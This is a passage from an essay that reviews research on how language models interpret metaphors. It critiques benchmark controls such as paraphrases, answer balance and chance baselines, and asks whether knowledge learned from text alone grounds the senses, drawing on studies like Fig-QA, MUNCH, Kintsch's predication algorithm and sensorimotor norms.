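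For the control, the researchers had Command R+, a language model from Cohere, rewrite every metaphorical sentence literally. They kept the original answers and did not check the new sentences by hand before testing. The table gives the Fig-QA results with the longest prompt.

| Model | Metaphors (%) | Literal paraphrases (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.93 | 78.20 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.91 | 76.42 |
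| Llama 3 8B | 76.17 | 81.58 |
| Mistral 7B | 76.42 | 80.67 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.58 | 79.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.24 | 80.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.48 | 85.51 |

The four small models did better on the paraphrases, and the three larger ones did better on the metaphors. On the other four collections, the seven models did better on the metaphors in 25 of 28 comparisons. It would be odd if metaphors were easier to understand than plain statements of the same thing, so Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri looked for another explanation.

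### Word overlap and sentence length

They proposed that the models rely on surface cues, such as word overlap or sentence length, that predict the answer without any need to interpret the metaphor. They measured overlap with the Levenshtein distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. "Released" and "fired" are a few edits apart, so the distance between the two sentences about the company is small. The table shows the average distance between the paired sentences and the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 72B.

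| Collection | Distance, metaphors | Accuracy (%) | Distance, paraphrases | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative-NLI | 6.07 | 95.43 | 24.22 | 88.58 |
| IMPLI | 12.37 | 95.04 | 35.21 | 87.57 |
| *FLUTE* | 23.60 | 87.50 | 37.20 | 86.69 |
| Fig-QA | 27.31 | 85.24 | 36.32 | 80.57 |
| Meta4XNLI | 101.44 | 90.47 | 108.42 | 88.63 |

Some of these results fit their proposal. Paraphrasing increased the distance and lowered the accuracy in every collection. The two collections with the most similar sentences had the highest scores and lost the most when Command R+ rewrote them. But Meta4XNLI has by far the largest distances and the longest sentences, and Qwen did better on it than on Fig-QA, which has the shortest sentences. The distance also counts characters without adjusting for length, so long sentences get large distances even if they share most of their words. The comparison uses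 only averages for five collections and one model.

High word overlap probably makes a question easier by leaving only one word to interpret, but it doesn't give away the answer. "Fired" and "hired" leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, so a model that counted shared words would find both versions equally likely to follow. In IMPLI, overlap can even favour the wrong answer. "He absorbed the costs for the accident" implies that he paid for them, but "absorbed" appears again in the sentence that doesn't follow, "he absorbed the sunlight after the accident".

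Weak wrong answers are a more serious problem with these collections. In 2022, *FLUTE* criticized older collections for pairing "He absorbed the knowledge or beliefs of his tribe" with "He absorbed the beverages of his tribe". A reader can tell that beverages aren't beliefs without understanding the metaphor. *FLUTE* suggested a real contradiction instead, in which he "utterly decimated" those beliefs.

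### Who wrote the paraphrases

Command R+ has to interpret "Her mind is a steel trap" before it can rewrite it in literal words, so the literal version of the test contains Command R+'s interpretations, including the mistaken ones. It rewrote this sentence as "Her mind is very sharp and she has an excellent memory", which is still partly metaphorical. The question was whether it follows that she remembers everything, no matter how insignificant. Qwen 2.5 72B answered that it doesn't, and the researchers counted this as an error, although a person can have an excellent memory without remembering everything. In another item, Command R+ turned a fashion house's muse into someone who "worked as a model" there. This changed the correct answer, since a fashion model need not be a muse.

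Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri list such faults among the causes of the errors, but they don't report how often each occurred. On Fig-QA, Qwen 2.5 72B got 193 items right with the metaphor and wrong with the paraphrase. Its total was only about 102 items lower with the paraphrases, so it must have got roughly 90 items wrong with the metaphor and right with the paraphrase.

The quality of the paraphrases could also explain why they helped small models and hurt large ones. A paraphrase gives a small model an interpretation that it might not have reached by itself, while a large model that can already interpret the metaphor gains little and is hurt by the errors. This would also tend to bring the models' scores closer together, and the seven models spread over only 9 points on the paraphrases, compared with almost 19 on the Fig-QA metaphors. Llama 3 8B also scored lower when Mistral 7B wrote the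 paraphrases instead of Command R+ (79.39% rather than 81.58%). This evidence isn't proof, but word overlap can't explain the same pattern, because paraphrasing reduced the overlap for all seven models and four of them improved.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude that overlap and length influence the scores more than metaphor does. Their results show that scores depend heavily on the prompt and on how researchers built the collection, but they don't establish that conclusion. The small models' results on Fig-QA are evidence against it, because removing the metaphor raised those models' scores by up to seven points. For the large models, the control would need paraphrases that people had written or checked.

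### Wrong answers that tempt

In Fig-QA, the wrong answer is always the opposite of the right one, or nearly the opposite. Neither option for the plywood sentence is about wood, so a model that took the sentence literally would find no matching answer. In other tests, the wrong answer is the literal reading.

In *MiQA*, the 2022 test on which very large models came close to people, a model given "I see what you mean" has to choose between "My eyes are working well" and "I understand you". A model that always preferred the figurative answer would do well on such questions, so half of the 300 questions run in the opposite direction. Given "My eyes are working well", the model must pick the sentence that implies it, which is the literal "I see what you are pointing at" and not "I see what you mean". A model that always picks the figurative sentence, or always the literal one, therefore scores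 50% overall. The researchers also scored the answers after an empty prompt and after an unrelated question. In both cases PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, stayed within nine points of 50%, so the answers alone did little to help it choose correctly.

GPT-3 Davinci scored 89.3% when it had to find what a metaphor implied, but 77.3% in the opposite direction. With five solved examples it reached 98.7% and 95.7%, close to people's 99.6% and 96.4%. PaLM picked the right implication from a set of options in 89.7% of cases, but only 71.7% of its replies were correct when it had to say in its own words whether a metaphor could imply something literal. Asked whether "I have to move ahead with my project" could imply that a trolley would help, it suggested that the sentence might refer to the trolley problem in ethics. All the metaphors in *MiQA* are conventional, so a model could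 also do well by knowing the second meanings of words, such as "understand" for "see".

MUNCH, first described in *Metaphor Understanding Challenge Dataset for LLMs* (2024), applies the same idea to single words in news, fiction, academic writing and conversation. According to Tong's *Dissecting Incongruity* (2026), each sentence has one metaphorical word, and the model must say which of two substitutes preserves the meaning, or answer that both or neither do. Tong took the wrong substitutes from the word's literal sense in the lexical database WordNet. In a sentence about someone's "progress up the company ladder", the right substitute is "hierarchy" and the wrong one is "steps".

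Tong tested two LLaMA models and GPT-3.5, and most of their average scores were below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. But the four answers aren't equally common. Of the 1,492 questions, 1,072 have one right word, 375 have none and 45 have two. If the right word comes first half the time, a program that always answered "the first word" would score about 36%, more than any of the models averaged. LLaMA-13B had the best average, 33%. It usually chose a single word but couldn't reliably choose the right one. The other two models often answered that both words fit, which is correct for only 3% of the questions.

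Tong takes this as a sign that the models confuse the source domain with the target domain. That may be so, but models that tend to accept any suggested word would give the same result. Tong's analysis also found a weakness in the control. The wrong words were meant to attract a model that relies on similarity between words, but in a standard set of word embeddings the right words tended to be closer to the metaphorical word, so a model that always chose the nearer word would often be right. A substitute word also captures only part of a metaphor. Liu and colleagues had already pointed out that paraphrase tasks can miss the emotion a speaker intends, such as the contempt in calling someone's commitment plywood. Tong tested only these three models on the MUNCH questions, and all of them predate GPT-4, so the low scores don't show how newer models would do.

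Each of the 900 Danish items in *DAMETA* (Schneidermann, Nimb and colleagues, 2026) offers four paraphrases written by people: the right one, a literal misreading, a wrong figurative reading, and one that contradicts the right one. Picking the literal misreading can indicate that a model hasn't recognised the metaphor, while picking the wrong figurative reading can indicate that it has recognised the metaphor but not worked out what it means. Fig-QA offers only the contradiction as a wrong answer, so it can't separate these two failures.

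Schneidermann and colleagues tested seven models with two kinds of prompt. When the prompt mentioned that the word was a metaphor, the wrong figurative reading misled the models most, whereas without that hint the literal misreading did. Telling a model that a word is a metaphor therefore gives it part of the interpretation. Tong found a similar effect with LLaMA-30B, whose accuracy on whole sentences rose from 14% to 27% when the prompt identified the metaphorical word. Ichien and colleagues didn't mention metaphor in their question to GPT-4, but asking for the better "interpretation" may also be a hint.

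### What models write and associate

Another approach is to study what models write rather than how they answer multiple-choice questions. In *Probing Semantic Alignment*, Ye and colleagues did this with seven models, the newest of which were OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025.

They had each model write literal interpretations of Fig-QA metaphors, and then used an embedding model to turn each interpretation into a point, M. They compared it with three other points: R, the human interpretation of the metaphor; R′, the human interpretation of the other metaphor in the pair; and S, a literal sentence written by a model. Three points define a plane, and Ye and colleagues measured how far M lies from it. If u and v are two perpendicular directions of length 1 within the plane, the distance is:

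d = ‖(M − R) − ((M − R)·u)u − ((M − R)·v)v‖

The formula takes the vector from R to M, subtracts the component along the plane, and measures the length of what remains. If this distance is small, the interpretation is supposed to be about the same attribute as the metaphor.

The measure does detect interpretations that miss the intended meaning. One model took "The monks had the honor of a lawyer" to mean that they had the privilege of legal representation, and the distance was 0.79. For "The monks had the honor of a knight" it wrote that they had "a prestigious recognition", and the distance was 0.12.

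But the plane contains R′ as well as R, and R′ is normally the opposite interpretation, so an interpretation with exactly the wrong meaning would lie on the plane, at a distance of zero. For "I have the appetite of an elephant", the model wrote "I have a very large appetite", at a distance of 0.14. For "I have the appetite of a chipmunk", it wrote "I have a very small appetite", at a distance of 0.16. Both metaphors share the same plane, so swapping the answers would have given the same two distances. The measure can show that an interpretation is about appetite, but not whether it gets the size of the appetite right.

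The average distance ranged from 0.18 for GPT-4o to 0.29 for Llama 3.1 8B. Ye and colleagues regard these distances as evidence that interpretations drift from the intended attribute, but they did not measure distances for interpretations written by other people, which would also differ in wording. They had one student rate 50 of o3-mini's interpretations from 0 to 2. The 25 with small distances averaged 1.96, and the 25 with large distances averaged 0.84. The measure therefore separates good interpretations from bad ones at the extremes, although the student rated 7 of the 25 distant interpretations fully correct.

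A second experiment tested whether models associate a metaphorical word with the same literal words regardless of context. Ye and colleagues took words from MUNCH, such as "appealed" in "The council appealed by case stated", and asked models for twenty substitutes, once with the sentence and once without it. An item scored 1 if the two lists shared a word. Otherwise, its score was the highest similarity between a word on one list and a word on the other. Average scores on this task and its reverse, in which models proposed metaphorical words for literal ones, ranged from 65% to 82%. Even among the more novel metaphors, DeepSeek-R1 scored 1 on more than half.

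This is weak evidence that models ignore context. One shared word in two lists of twenty is an easy criterion to meet, and "appealed" means much the same in that sentence as it does by itself. People would probably score high too, but Ye and colleagues didn't test any. They also caution that a high score doesn't prove insensitivity to context. The result mainly confirms that models have stable associations between words, which can help them with familiar metaphors and mislead them when the context calls for other associations.

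In the third experiment, Ye and colleagues asked models whether sentences from MUNCH were metaphorical, both in their original form and after altering them. When they replaced the metaphorical word with a related one of the wrong part of speech, as in "The council complainant by case stated", the share of sentences called metaphorical rose from 34.7% to 43.7% for GPT-4 and from 28.7% to 46.4% for DeepSeek-R1. When they put the words in random order, GPT-4's rate fell to 12.9%. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near 50% however the sentences were altered.

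Ye and colleagues suggest that models treat odd grammar as a sign of metaphor. That is plausible, but all the original sentences contained a metaphor, so the experiment can't show how often the models would wrongly label a damaged literal sentence as metaphorical. The replacement was also possible for only about 1,300 of the 2,900 sentences, so the two rates come from different sets. Most people also couldn't tell whether a sentence like "The council complainant by case stated" is metaphorical.

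### A score of 50% with four options

Ye and colleagues also report a multiple-choice check on Fig-QA metaphors, in which the seven models scored between 46.0% and 51.7%. The check had four options. For "This blanket is as insulating as a wet tissue", they were that the blanket does not keep the speaker warm, that it keeps the speaker very warm, that it is really cozy, and that it makes the speaker feel quite warm. Random guessing would score 25%, so the models did about twice as well as chance. Ye and colleagues call the scores near chance, which would be true if there were two options.

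The options also make the item easier. Three of them mean the same thing, so the odd one out is always the right answer. A model that always chose it could score 100% without reading the metaphor.

The low scores are therefore surprising. GPT-4 scored 50.8% here but 91.27% when Ichien and colleagues gave it two options for sentences from the same collection. Adding two rewordings of the wrong answer shouldn't lower a model's score by 40 points. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much weaker model, also came within six points of GPT-4o. When such different models score about the same, the items themselves may be limiting them. For example, the answer key could be wrong for half the items, though that is only a guess. Until someone reruns the check, it is poor evidence that models can't interpret Fig-QA metaphors, and it can't outweigh the high scores.

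### Controls for a better test

A sound test would need to measure how well a model does without the metaphor. *MiQA*'s prompts without a question are one way to do this. A stricter test for paired metaphors would give the model only the last word, such as "plywood", and the two answers. If the model still chooses "She was uncommitted", its correct answer to the full item doesn't show that it used the rest of the sentence. "The meteor was as bright as coal" is a better item if "coal" alone doesn't lead the model to the answer. Researchers could then report the model's accuracy with full sentences on the items it fails when given only the last word.

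A literal control question should separate knowledge of the source from the ability to apply it to the target. "Her bookshelf is as sturdy as plywood", with answers about whether the shelf is strong, requires the same fact about plywood but doesn't require applying it to a person's character. A model that fails this question lacks the knowledge, while one that passes it but fails the question about commitment has trouble with the metaphor. The two sentences have nearly the same length and wording, so word overlap can't explain a difference in results. The control also doesn't need another model to interpret the metaphor first.

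A test should also make each answer correct equally often, and its wrong options should include a literal misreading, a wrong figurative reading and the opposite of the correct meaning. Adding a set of questions that all have the same right answer also helps. *Lexical-Semantic Resources as a Culture-Aware Basis for Benchmarking and Evaluation of LLMs* (Norman, Nimb and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set in a Danish test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. The right answer is always "same sense", and in earlier experiments GPT-3.5 had answered "different senses" to nearly every question. A model that always answers "same sense" would get a perfect score, so such a set is only useful alongside a balanced one.

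Researchers should also ask each question in several wordings, with and without the word "metaphor", and report the spread of the scores. Enough people should answer the same questions, with the same options, to reveal faulty items. Schneidermann and colleagues tested people on only 5% of their items, or about 45. Tests of detection also need literal sentences, so that a model can't succeed by calling everything a metaphor. The items must be new to the model, which gets harder to guarantee each year for a public test like Fig-QA.

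## Can text supply the knowledge that metaphors call on?

A model that fails the question about a plywood bookshelf lacks a fact that carpenters know. Researchers disagree about whether a model could learn such facts from text alone. Part of the dispute is about what meaning is, and the rest is about how much of what people perceive gets written down, which is easier to measure.

### Form without meaning

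The best-known argument that text isn't enough comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (the letters stand for natural language understanding). They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or the movements of a speaker's mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding as getting from an expression to the intention that a speaker communicates with it. Someone who says "Open the window!", for example, wants an actual window opened. A program trained to predict text is given expressions but never the intentions paired with them, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn which intentions go with which expressions, however much text it is trained on.

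Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, who live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus that knows no English taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because a coherent reply is enough. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, since it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" and A will probably be satisfied. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here.

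A metaphor test is closer to the small talk in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment than to the bear attack. In Fig-QA, the metaphor and both answers are text, and choosing "She was uncommitted" doesn't require identifying an actual sheet of plywood. If A and B had often complained about plywood, the octopus would probably choose correctly. Bender and Koller could reply that, by their definition, the octopus still wouldn't understand the sentence. But then their argument gives no reason to expect low scores on such a test, and high scores don't refute it.

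The bear example is a riskier prediction. Bender and Koller put A's question to GPT-2, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Assistants in 2026 give sensible advice about bears and sticks, partly because people have written a lot about both. But they have also learned from human ratings and often from images, so they aren't quite the pure text predictors the argument concerns. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that intelligence needs grounding but predicting language does not, and they cite models that have passed the Turing test as proof.

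*Symbols and grounding in large language models* proposes setting the definitions aside. Informed people disagree about how much grounding matters even for human concepts, so a lack of grounding can't disqualify a model in advance. If researchers can't measure any difference between what grounded and ungrounded systems represent, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for this question.

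### What people write down

A more practical objection is that people seldom write down what is obvious. Jonathan Gordon and Benjamin Van Durme called this reporting bias in 2013, and pointed out that how often text mentions something is a poor guide to how often it happens. In large collections of English, for example, "murdered" appears more often than "breathed". A model that treated these frequencies as real-world rates would have a distorted picture of human life, and its training text might never mention that a newborn can't hold a pencil.

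Reporting bias probably does less harm to metaphor comprehension than to common sense in general. According to Ortony's theory of salience imbalance, speakers tend to choose a source for a property that people find striking. People do write about striking properties, so many writers mention that turtles are slow, while few mention that they have necks. The bias even leaves out some of the facts that a reader of "The computer is a turtle" would have to ignore. The bias is more of a problem for sentences like the one about the newborn in kindergarten, which depend on something too obvious to mention.

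A metaphor also carries information about its source. Someone who writes "Her commitment is as sturdy as oak" is describing a person but assumes that oak is sturdy, so a model trained on the sentence can learn this about oak even if nobody has written "oak is sturdy". Ironic comparisons can mislead the model. Someone who says that instructions were "as clear as mud" relies on the hearer knowing that mud isn't clear, and a model that learned about mud only from this phrase would learn that mud is clear. It needs other sentences about mud to correct the error.

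Studies of blind people give some evidence of what language can convey. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) cite research in which people born with limited vision represented colour concepts much as sighted people do. But in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite a 2019 study in which blind participants had much more trouble than sighted ones in sorting animals by colour. Blind people can also touch and hear the things they read about, so they aren't a close match for a model trained on text. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) accept that knowledge can come both through the senses and through language alone.

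### Interpreting "my lawyer is a shark" from word counts

Long before current language models, the psychologist Walter Kintsch tried to interpret metaphors using only statistics about which words occur together. His predication algorithm, described in *Metaphor comprehension* (Kintsch, 2000), starts from Glucksberg's claim that "My lawyer is a shark" puts the lawyer in a wider category of predatory creatures. Kintsch objected that a shark belongs to many categories, including fish, and that Glucksberg had picked the right one by intuition, whereas a program has to pick it without being given the answer.

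Kintsch represented words by latent semantic analysis, an older kind of embedding. A computer counted which words occurred in which of about 37,000 documents, roughly 11 million words in all, and compressed the counts so that each word became a list of 300 numbers. The relatedness of two words is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the lists point the same way and about 0 when the words are unrelated. For "shark" it was .74 with "fins", .74 with "dolphin" and −.01 with "lawyer".

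The algorithm has four steps:

1. Find the m words closest to the source, "shark".
2. Among these, choose the k words closest to the target, "lawyer".
3. Discard any whose cosine with either word is below .14, which is well above the average for two random words.
4. Average the lists for "lawyer", "shark" and the words that remain.

An invented example uses lists of three numbers, which stand for law, the sea and violence. The numbers in real lists have no such labels.

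| Word | Law | Sea | Violence | Cosine with "shark" | Cosine with "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 6 | 0 | 2 | .10 | 1 |
| shark | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | .10 |
| dolphin | 0 | 5 | 1 | .99 | .06 |
| fins | 0 | 3 | 0 | .95 | 0 |
| vicious | 1 | 0 | 3 | .30 | .60 |
| judge | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | .95 |

Let m be 3 and k be 1. The three words closest to "shark" are "dolphin", "fins" and "vicious". Of these, "vicious" is closest to "lawyer", and its cosines with "shark" and "lawyer" are both above .14. The average of "lawyer", "shark" and "vicious" is (2.33, 1, 2). Comparing this list with other words shows what it means.

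| Compared with | "lawyer" alone | Average of "lawyer" and "shark" | Predication |
|---|---|---|---|
| judge | .95 | .82 | .72 |
| fins | 0 | .41 | .31 |
| vicious | .60 | .65 | .82 |

Averaging "lawyer" and "shark" makes the lawyer considerably more fishy but hardly more vicious. The algorithm makes the lawyer much more vicious and somewhat less fishy than averaging does. "My shark is a lawyer" would give a different result, because step 1 would start from the neighbours of "lawyer".

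With the real lists, Kintsch set m to 500 and k to 5. The result was closer to viciousness than "lawyer" had been, slightly closer to fishiness, and about as close to legal words. The plain average was much closer to "shark" (.83) and "fish" (.58) than to viciousness or any of the legal words. The target, "lawyer", largely determined which features of sharks affected the result. Glucksberg had listed four relevant features of sharks, such as being vicious and tenacious, and five irrelevant ones, such as having gills. The irrelevant features were more closely related to "shark" (.28 on average, against .06), but the relevant ones were more closely related to "lawyer" (.08 against .01).

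The algorithm's result depends on m, the number of neighbours it considers. With m at 100, none of the words near "shark" was close enough to "lawyer", so the metaphor had no effect. The results at 500, 1,000 and 1,250 were about the same, but at 1,500 the fish properties began to return. Kintsch also chose the comparison words himself. The program produces 300 numbers, and someone who already understands the metaphor has to decide to compare them with "viciousness".

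Some limits come from the word lists themselves. Like other embeddings, they show that sharks and fins are related but not how, as Kintsch conceded. They also cover only aspects of meaning people put into words. He added that language evolved to talk about perception and action, so one shouldn't underestimate how much of the human world words can encode.

Opposites are a more serious problem for a test like Fig-QA, where the two answers are usually opposites. Words such as "sturdy" and "flimsy" occur in similar sentences, so word statistics tend to place them close together. An algorithm like Kintsch's could link the plywood sentence to sturdiness without determining whether plywood is sturdy or flimsy. Yang and colleagues tested models on 349 adjectives, each with a synonym and an antonym, and checked which of the two was nearer to the adjective in a model's embeddings. Guessing gives 50%,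 and the best model, BERT, reached 72.21%. In a typical error, "sugarless" was closer to "sugary" than to "unsweetened". For the gap in "Hummingbirds are the ___ birds in the world", BERT gave "largest" a probability of 0.47 and "smallest" 0.13. Reporting bias can't explain this error, because plenty of books say that hummingbirds are the smallest. Larger models make far fewer such mistakes when they answer questions, but the distance between two embeddings is still a poor guide to which end of a scale a word belongs on.

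### Predicting the senses from embeddings

Psychologists measure sensory knowledge by asking people how strongly they experience a thing through each sense. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected such ratings for 3,000 Chinese words. People rated each word from 0 to 5 on eleven scales, which covered sight, hearing, taste, smell, touch, sensations inside the body, and actions with five parts of the body. The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from embeddings trained only on text from web pages and news. They chose embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers, since a large language model might have been trained on images or published ratings.

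For each scale, the prediction is a weighted sum of the numbers in a word's embedding:

rating ≈ b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₙeₙ

A program chose the weights using nine tenths of the words, predicted ratings for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until it had predicted every word. Across 2,859 words, the rank correlation between predicted and human ratings averaged .62. It was highest for sight (.78), high for hearing, low for smell, and lowest for taste (.39). The predictions for "breakfast" are typical. People rated it 4.5 for taste and 3.9 for smell, while the program predicted 3.0 and 2.3, which were too low but still high compared with most words.

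Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, seem to contradict this ranking. They used three kinds of embedding to predict ratings of 34,110 English words and phrases. A small neural network had an average squared error between 0.016 and 0.017, compared with 0.028 for always guessing the average rating. The errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that word statistics capture taste and smell well.

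The two studies measure different things. More than 80% of the Chinese words scored below 1 for taste and for smell, since most things have neither. A program that predicts a low number for nearly every word will make small errors, but it will do badly at ranking words whose true ratings are all close to zero. So text seems to be enough to distinguish "breakfast" from "longing" by taste. It is less clear whether it is enough to rank foods by taste, and neither overall figure shows this.

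The weights also come from human ratings, so the correlation measures how much information about the senses someone can extract from the embeddings with the help of those ratings. It doesn't show that a model trained on text would use the information by itself.

### Asking models directly

Xu and colleagues gave models the same instructions that human raters had received, then compared the models' ratings with the human ones for about 4,442 English words on eighteen scales. Seven scales, such as pleasantness, arousal and size, don't concern a particular sense or movement. The other eleven were the six sensory and five bodily scales used in the Chinese study. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had been trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini had also been trained on images.

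The models agreed with people well on most of the seven general scales, less well on the sensory scales and least on the bodily scales. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model resembled an individual person less than two people resemble each other. In 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, they found no evidence that it did. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the bodily scales, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

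The table gives the shortfall for each sense in standard deviations. Zero means the model agrees with a person as well as another person would, and a negative number means it agrees better.

| Sense | GPT-3.5 (text) | PaLM (text) | GPT-4 (text and images) | Gemini (text and images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 1.44 | 2.10 | −0.47 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | 3.98 | −0.43 | 3.84 |
| Hearing | 1.49 | 3.44 | 1.11 | 4.16 |
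| Inside the body | 1.84 | 3.46 | 0.11 | 4.06 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 4.85 | 0.30 | 4.22 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 5.46 | 0.05 | 5.03 |

Taste and smell were the weakest senses for both text-only models, which agrees with the Chinese correlations. The comparison is somewhat stricter for taste, because close agreement among people sets a higher standard for a model, and Chen and colleagues' raters agreed on taste more than on anything else. GPT-4 came close to people even on taste and smell, which pictures don't convey, so its results are hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on what models can learn from text.

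Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the results on the bodily scales. People may describe their movements less often than what they see (a form of reporting bias), or knowledge of movement may depend on having a body. Ratings alone can't distinguish between them. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a later study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved the models' other ratings. This suggests that the models do poorly partly because they don't know how people use such scales.

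The most recent evidence is from *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026), which tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In one experiment, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, including colour, taste and smell, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings had a correlation of .76 with human ratings, compared with about .87 between two groups of people. Larger models matched human ratings more closely.

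The gap between models and people was much wider when the prompt didn't name a scale. Chlapanis and colleagues gave the models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that came to mind for each. They sorted the replies into sensory and bodily content, inner states, social content and verbal associations. The models produced more verbal associations than people and fewer feelings. No model's correlation with people exceeded .38, compared with an estimated .97 for people with each other, and larger models did no better. The models' replies could still be reasonable. "Law" is a good association for "justice", though it differs from anger at a particular injustice.

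The second experiment matters for metaphor because targets are often abstract, like commitment. A two-choice test resembles the rating experiment because its answers name the property, so models may do better on it than when they have to describe what a comparison suggests about a person without being given the property. This is only an inference, because the experiment used single words.

### Whether pictures help

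If the problem is a lack of perception, training on images should help. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 was greatest on the scales most closely connected with sight. How closely a scale was connected with sight accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's advantage, and for 26% of the variation in Gemini's advantage over PaLM. But the models also differ in size and training, and OpenAI and Google have published few details, so images may not be the cause.

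Yang and colleagues made a better comparison, using four pairs of open models in which the model with vision was built directly on the text-only one. They wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions that people could answer by imagining the experience, such as which fruit has the roughest skin (the options included pineapple and banana). The models with vision scored higher by 1.6 to 3.4 points, an average of only 2.32. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) similarly found GPT-4o no better than GPT-4 at rating 3,611 words, although GPT-4o's training covered audio and video as well as images.

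The best model in Yang and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69.04%, while people scored 86%. The model was weak only on the questions about sight.

| Questions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sight | 60.00 | 85.20 |
| Hearing, touch, taste and smell | 91.63 | 88.00 |

This seems to reverse the earlier findings, in which sight did best and taste worst, but most of the sight questions don't ask for facts about how things look. One asks which way the lower half of the numeral 3 opens if you cut it across the middle. The answer is left, but Claude said up. Models did better on colours than on shapes, symbols and positions of the body. The taste questions ask which food is least likely to be bitter, which a reader of cookery books could answer. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but the distinction between remembering a property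 and working out a changed shape is still useful.

### Bodily verbs in Fig-QA

*LMs stand their Ground* (Wicke, 2023) tests whether language models interpret a metaphor less well when it involves an action of the body. Wicke used ratings from a 2014 study in which students judged, from 1 to 7, how much the meaning of each of 687 verbs involves the human body. He found 1,438 Fig-QA sentences that contained these verbs. In "She dances like a turtle", the verb "dances" is rated 6.50, while "faded" in "The pants were as faded as the memory of pogs" is rated 2.36.

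Wicke tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families, with the probability method that Liu and colleagues had used. The models did slightly better on the bodily verbs, though they should have done worse if models struggle with what they have never experienced.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Correlation with bodily rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, small | 59.4 | .062* |
| GPT-3, large | 66.7 | .056* |
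| OPT, small | 56.1 | .033 |
| OPT, medium | 62.7 | .056* |
| GPT-Neo, small | 53.5 | .022 |
| GPT-NeoX, medium | 64.8 | .073** |
| GPT-2, small | 59.7 | .037 |
| GPT-2 XL, medium | 60.6 | .069** |

One asterisk marks a result that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, and two mark less than 1%. Wicke's explanation is that bodily metaphors tend to be conventional. English has so many set expressions based on grasping, falling and standing that a model can learn what they mean without having a body. He checked that the effect wasn't due to the verb's length, frequency, concreteness or the age at which children learn it.

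The effect is tiny, since even a correlation of .073 accounts for only about half of one percent of the variation in whether a model answered correctly. Wicke notes that including the bodily rating always improved the statistical fit, but adding a variable to this kind of regression can't make the fit worse. The ratings may also miss the relevant knowledge. In "She dances like a turtle", the rating applies to "dances", but distinguishing the sentence from its pair, which has a fairy instead of a turtle, depends on knowledge of turtles and fairies. Wicke's results are therefore weak evidence about whether text teaches models what turtles are like, though they do count against the idea that any mention of the body makes a metaphor harder for a model.

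### What text conveys about a source

Text is best at conveying the value that people attach to things. In Xu and colleagues' study, even the pleasantness ratings from GPT-3.5, which was trained without images, correlated with people's at .90. This kind of knowledge may be all a model needs to distinguish a mattress that is like a cloud from one that is like a pile of rocks. However, the values a model learns are those of whoever wrote its training text.

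Text also conveys the properties people mention, including many they discovered by taste, hearing or touch. A model can learn from text that lemons are sour, pineapples are rough and turtles are slow. It may be less reliable about finer differences, such as whether limes are sourer than lemons, but metaphors seldom depend on these because speakers usually choose a source that is well known for the property.

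Knowledge that a person would get by imagining a movement or turning a shape round is harder to learn from text. If someone says that a new rule fits a company "like a left glove on a right hand", a model can easily infer from text that the rule fits badly. But if a colleague suggests turning the rule inside out, the model also has to know that a left glove turned inside out fits the right hand. A person can find this out by trying on the glove. The model might have read it, or worked it out from what it had read about gloves.

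## Can training on text produce mappings between domains?

A model can learn from text that generals attack fortresses and that critics attack theories. To understand an argument described in terms of war, it may also have to pair the elements of the two domains, such as the general with the critic and the fortress with the theory. Gentner's structure-mapping theory describes such pairings. The best-known program based on the theory, the Structure-Mapping Engine of 1989, can match the solar system with the atom only after a person has entered what attracts what and what revolves around what in each. Chalmers, French and Hofstadter objected in 1992 that the person who writes these descriptions has already solved most of the problem.

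### Counting the phrases that join two words

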